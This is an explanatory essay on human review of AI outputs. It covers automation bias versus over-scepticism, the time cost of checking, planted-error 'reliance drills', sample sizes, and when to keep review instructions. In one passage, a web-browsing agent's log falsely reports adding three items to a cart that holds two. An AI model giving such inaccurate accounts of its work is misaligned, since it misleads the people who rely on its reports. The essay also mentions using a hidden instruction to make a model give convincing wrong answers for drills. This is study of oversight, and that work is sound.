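Two studies found that people ignored good AI advice more often than they accepted bad AI advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from it, and it misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. The second rate rose above 10% when two AIs gave the same wrong answer. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed 315 attempts at quiz problems with ChatGPT. Students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly in 46 attempts (14.6%),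 and followed an incorrect suggestion in 13 (4.1%).

The quiz figures don't prove that the students were too sceptical. Both are shares of all attempts, and if ChatGPT was usually right, students had many more chances to ignore a correct suggestion than to follow a wrong one. For example, if it had been right in 270 of the attempts, students would have ignored 17% of its correct suggestions and followed 29% of its incorrect ones.

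### The case against uniform scepticism

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which physicians reasoned worse when ChatGPT's recommendations contained planted errors. *Trust, Scrutiny, or Collaboration?*, a commentary on that paper, argues that uniform scepticism is the wrong response to AI error. A physician who distrusts every recommendation also loses the benefit of the sound ones. Even in the group that received planted errors, half of the cases had sound recommendations, and the share would be much higher with a good system.

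epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of an article in the medical journal JAMA, goes further and raises the possibility that supervision by physicians sometimes lowers accuracy. Earlier sections described similar results for other reviewers, including people who questioned a chatbot and did worse than if they had always deferred to it. The sceptical reviewers in Beck and colleagues' study did better than others, but with an AI that was wrong more often than right.

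Reviewers rarely know in advance whether a recommendation is sound, and a physician who knew that it was wouldn't need to review it. Gaube and colleagues describe the most demanding form of oversight as intervening on wrong outputs while trusting a system that works well, but nobody can follow that as an instruction because it only describes successful oversight. According to epocrates, clinicians are sometimes unreliable judges of when to trust a model.

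Reviewers can avoid uniform scepticism if they know which outputs are more likely to be wrong. For example, if they know that most errors are in restated figures, they can be suspicious of those and accept most of the other outputs. If they can't tell outputs apart before checking them, they have to start with the same level of doubt for all of them. In that case, the commentary's objection is an argument for choosing that level carefully, based on the AI's accuracy and the harm each kind of error would do.

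Accepting a wrong answer from an AI and rejecting a correct one can do very different amounts of harm. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that accepting a wrong answer is worse for India's community health workers. A worker who rejects a chatbot's correct answer falls back on her training and her supervisors, while one who accepts a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. But that depends on having a good alternative to the AI. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an AI's accurate diagnosis, which could lead to the patient's death.

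### Rarer errors and newer models

The break-even bar rises as an AI improves, and Puppart and Aru's results illustrate the effect. Half of ChatGPT's answers in their study were wrong, and the rates at which students accepted right and wrong answers imply that the longer text raised their wrong decisions from 38% to 43%. If ChatGPT had been right 90% of the time and those rates had stayed the same, the text would have raised wrong decisions from 23% to 38%.

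Rare errors are also harder to catch. When the extraction system is right 90% of the time, an analyst who spends two minutes on each figure comes across a wrong one every 20 minutes on average. At 99%, the average gap is 3 hours and 20 minutes. Staying alert for that long is hard, and Hunter and colleagues cite research that describes vigilance as stressful.

Reviewers would miss a larger share of errors when a system is more accurate, even if their attention never lapsed. If missing a wrong figure and rejecting a right one are equally bad, the best threshold for Reviewer A, whose sensitivity is 2.17, catches about 53% of wrong figures when the system is right 90% of the time, but only about 15% when it is right 99% of the time. Trying to catch more would mean rejecting too many right figures. A high miss rate on a very accurate system can therefore result from sensible judgment as well as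 carelessness.

For the same reasons, results from experiments may not carry over to current systems. In the later physician trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, half of the cases had planted errors, and the AI in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments was wrong most of the time. People who see that many errors have more reason to be suspicious, and more chances to learn to recognize them, than people who see one a day.

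The errors in these experiments may also differ from those people meet in real use. Puppart and Aru collected their data in October 2024 with ChatGPT-4o, using puzzles for seventh and eighth graders. They selected wrong answers that looked trustworthy at first but contained mistakes a critical reader should notice. A current model would probably make few of those mistakes, and the ones it still makes may be harder to see. In other experiments the researchers wrote the errors, which can be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

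An organisation can partly adjust for how often its system errs by applying an experiment's miss and false-rejection rates to that system's accuracy, as in the calculation above. This doesn't adjust for the kinds of errors the system makes, so the organisation has to measure how its own reviewers handle them.

### What checking costs in time

The break-even rule leaves out the reviewer's time, which can be the biggest drawback of a review. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the AI's particular weaknesses or focused on borderline grades.

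Checking can take even longer when an AI agent has carried out a task in many steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) studies people supervising a web-browsing agent, and cites earlier work in which people sometimes took longer to verify an AI's work than they would have taken to do it themselves. In the paper's first study, 12 employees of a technology company used the agent for tasks such as ordering a pizza or comparing ticket prices. Sixteen of the 31 completed attempts at three set tasks ended with a wrong result. One participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained two.

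The researchers then designed a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with another 12 people, it reduced the time needed to find errors by about two-thirds of a standard deviation but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. When people missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than people using the old display. The sample is tiny, so these effects are uncertain, but they are a reason to measure accuracy as well as speed, since people may review faster but less well.

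For the extraction system, suppose Reviewer A needs two minutes for each figure. Reviewing all 200 takes 400 minutes and reduces the errors in the file from 20 to 15, or 80 minutes for each error removed. Now suppose the amber mark appears beside the 50 figures where a second program read a different number, including 16 of the 20 errors.

| | All 200 figures | The 50 marked figures | The other 150 |
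|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Wrong figures caught (70%) | 14 | 11.2 | 2.8 |
| Right figures rejected (5%) | 9 | 1.7 | 7.3 |
| Net errors removed | 5 | 9.5 | −4.5 |
| Minutes | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| Minutes per error removed | 80 | 10.5 | – |

Reviewing only the marked figures removes almost twice as many errors in a quarter of the time. Spending another five hours on the other 150 makes the file worse, because A rejects more correct figures among them than there are errors to catch. If a miss is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false rejection, reviewing the other 150 improves the file, and the owner has to decide whether the improvement is worth five hours.

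The saving depends entirely on the mark identifying figures that are more likely to be wrong. If it appeared at random, the 50 figures would contain about 5 errors, and each error removed would again take 80 minutes. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, show why an organisation should check first whether such a signal predicts errors. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that assessed both photographs and written specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed. People who could see that the assessments agreed still followed the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Seeing that the assessments disagreed made no difference to how often people followed it.

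Agreement between two programs may well be some evidence that a figure is correct. The owner can test this by having a specialist check a sample of marked and unmarked figures and comparing the error rates.

### Planting errors in real work

An organisation can test how its reviewers respond to an instruction by planting known mistakes among the outputs they review. Hunter and colleagues call this a reliance drill and compare it with the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff. A reviewer passes by noticing and reporting the mistake.

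They propose the drill mainly as a way to identify people who rely too much on AI, who would then get a warning or further training. No trial has yet shown that the drill reduces deference. They outline a trial in which about 150 medical students would answer questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills followed by feedback. Even if the drill itself doesn't reduce deference, the method can still measure the effect of an instruction.

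Counting only missed errors would reward suspicion, so the following procedure also measures false rejections and time.

1. Choose errors that the system really makes. For the extraction system, that means restoring the old number for some restated figures, along with a few of its other known mistakes. Hunter and colleagues show that a hidden instruction can make a language model give a convincing wrong answer, which is quicker, but those errors may not resemble its usual ones.

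2. Make sure that no seeded error can leave the building. The software should hold each file until someone has removed them. Hunter and colleagues suggest blocking doctors from sending emails during a drill, letting them suspend it in an emergency, and never running one on live systems where a mistake could be catastrophic, such as nuclear command.

3. Assign the instructions at random. If volunteers get the new instruction, or one office gets it and another doesn't, differences between the people may look like an effect of the wording. Analysts who sit together may also share what they were told, in which case the owner should assign whole teams.

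4. Record misses, false rejections and minutes. The seeded errors give the miss rate. For false rejections, a specialist can check every other figure that the reviewers changed, which in A's usual review is about 23 figures in a file of 200.

5. Explain the results to the reviewers, including how many right figures they changed. Hunter and colleagues warn that drills can make people anxious or too sceptical of AI, and recommend a conversation afterwards to prevent this.

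Seeded errors also raise the error rate, which can make reviewers more alert than usual. Adding five errors to a file that already has 20 makes little difference, but adding five to a file with only two errors more than triples the total. The owner of a very accurate system should therefore plant fewer errors and run the test for longer.

Reviewers should know that the organisation sometimes plants errors, but not when. Knowing this could make them somewhat more careful, but it affects both groups equally, so the comparison between instructions remains fair.

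### How many seeded errors a test needs

Suppose that reviewers miss 30% of errors with the current instruction and the owner hopes that a new one will reduce this to 20%. By convention, a test should have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference if it exists (its power) and a 5% chance of reporting one if it doesn't. The number of seeded errors needed for each instruction is then approximately

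n = 7.85 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.3 − 0.2)² = 290

where 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. Halving the difference, from 30% to 25%, would raise the number to about 1,250.

The figure of 290 assumes that each seeded error goes to a different reviewer. Ten errors given to one person provide less information than ten given to ten people, because some people catch most errors and others catch few. If each reviewer sees m seeded errors, the total has to be 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large, where ρ measures how similar one person's results are. In Puppart and Aru's data, the share of wrong answers that each student accepted had a standard deviation of 29 points, compared with the 25 expected if the students had all been alike, which gives a rough estimate of 0.1 for ρ.

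| Seeded errors per reviewer | Seeded errors per instruction | Reviewers per instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 290 |
| 5 | 406 | 81 |
| 10 | 551 | 55 |
| 20 | 841 | 42 |

With a ρ of 0.1, a test with fewer than 29 reviewers per instruction can't reach 80% power, however many errors each reviewer sees. Few organisations have that many people doing the same review.

A team of ten could instead have each analyst use both instructions, in random order, and compare each analyst's results under the two. This removes the effect of differences in reviewing skill. Each analyst would need about 29 seeded errors under each instruction, or six files with five errors apiece. But people can't forget an instruction they have read, so the method works better for a required step, which the software can turn on and off, than for a warning.

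False rejections are easier to measure because there are so many right figures. Distinguishing a 5% rate from a 10% rate takes about 430 right figures for each instruction, compared with the 180 in one file, if the results are independent. It takes more if each analyst reviews many of the figures.

At the other extreme, Hunter and colleagues suggest planting a medical error in perhaps one of every thousand emails that an AI drafts for doctors. That may be enough to monitor how a hospital's doctors use the system over the years, but comparing two instructions at that rate would require at least 290,000 emails for each.

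### Testing again after some weeks

An instruction that works on the first day may not work a month later. Hoes and colleagues questioned their US participants again after a week, and all the effects had disappeared, including the unwanted scepticism about true claims. Those participants had seen the material only once. Analysts who see a notice every day may instead stop noticing it because of habituation, a weakening response to something repeated. Bo and colleagues suggest varying the wording of a disclaimer or showing it only when errors are especially likely.

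People can also reject more AI advice as they make more decisions. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* reports that people who considered themselves experts in personal finance accepted an AI's advice less and less over a series of decisions, although the advice was always appropriate and they got no feedback on their choices. The paper attributes this to the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's advice with their own judgment. The decline was smaller when the AI gave no advice on some decisions. The paper also describes a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using an AI because they found its input too burdensome to evaluate.

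The owner should therefore repeat the test after about six weeks, with new seeded errors and the same measurements. If misses have returned to their old level, the instruction's effect has probably worn off. If false rejections have risen, reviewers may be tired of weighing the software's figures against their own, and giving them fewer figures to review may help more than another reminder.

### Keeping, changing or dropping an instruction

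The results of the second test matter more than those of the first, because they are closer to what the organisation will get from then on. The owner should apply the measured rates to the number of right and wrong figures in a normal file, without the seeded errors, and calculate

benefit = k × misses prevented − false rejections added

where k is how many times as costly a miss is as a false rejection. The owner should choose k before seeing the results, since it is tempting to pick the value that favours an instruction one has written.

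| Result of the second test | Decision |
|---|---|
| The benefit is worth more than the extra minutes | Keep the instruction |
| Misses fell, but false rejections or extra minutes cancel the gain | Change it, usually by limiting it to the outputs most likely to be wrong |
| Misses did not fall, in a test large enough to detect a useful difference | Drop it, unless it saves time or reduces false rejections |

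The manager's request for a stricter review shows why the rule is useful. The request reduced A's misses from 30% to 20%, so it would have looked like a success in a test that recorded only misses. The next table compares it with A's usual review and with a request for stricter review of only the 50 marked figures.

| | Usual review | Stricter for all 200 | Stricter for the 50 marked |
|---|---|---|---|
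| Misses | 6 | 4 | 4.4 |
| False rejections | 9 | 18 | 10.7 |
| Total cost if k = 1 | 15 | 22 | 15.1 |
| Total cost if k = 3 | 27 | 30 | 23.9 |

If both kinds of error are equally serious, the owner should drop the request, since even the limited version achieves nothing. If a miss is three times as serious as the other error, the request still does harm when it applies to every figure, but it is worth keeping for the marked ones.

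Small tests will often be inconclusive. If the results are compatible with both a useful gain and a real loss, the owner can continue the test or keep the current instruction. If an instruction adds a minute to every figure, the owner should adopt it only with evidence that it helps, because it adds 200 minutes per file whether or not it works.
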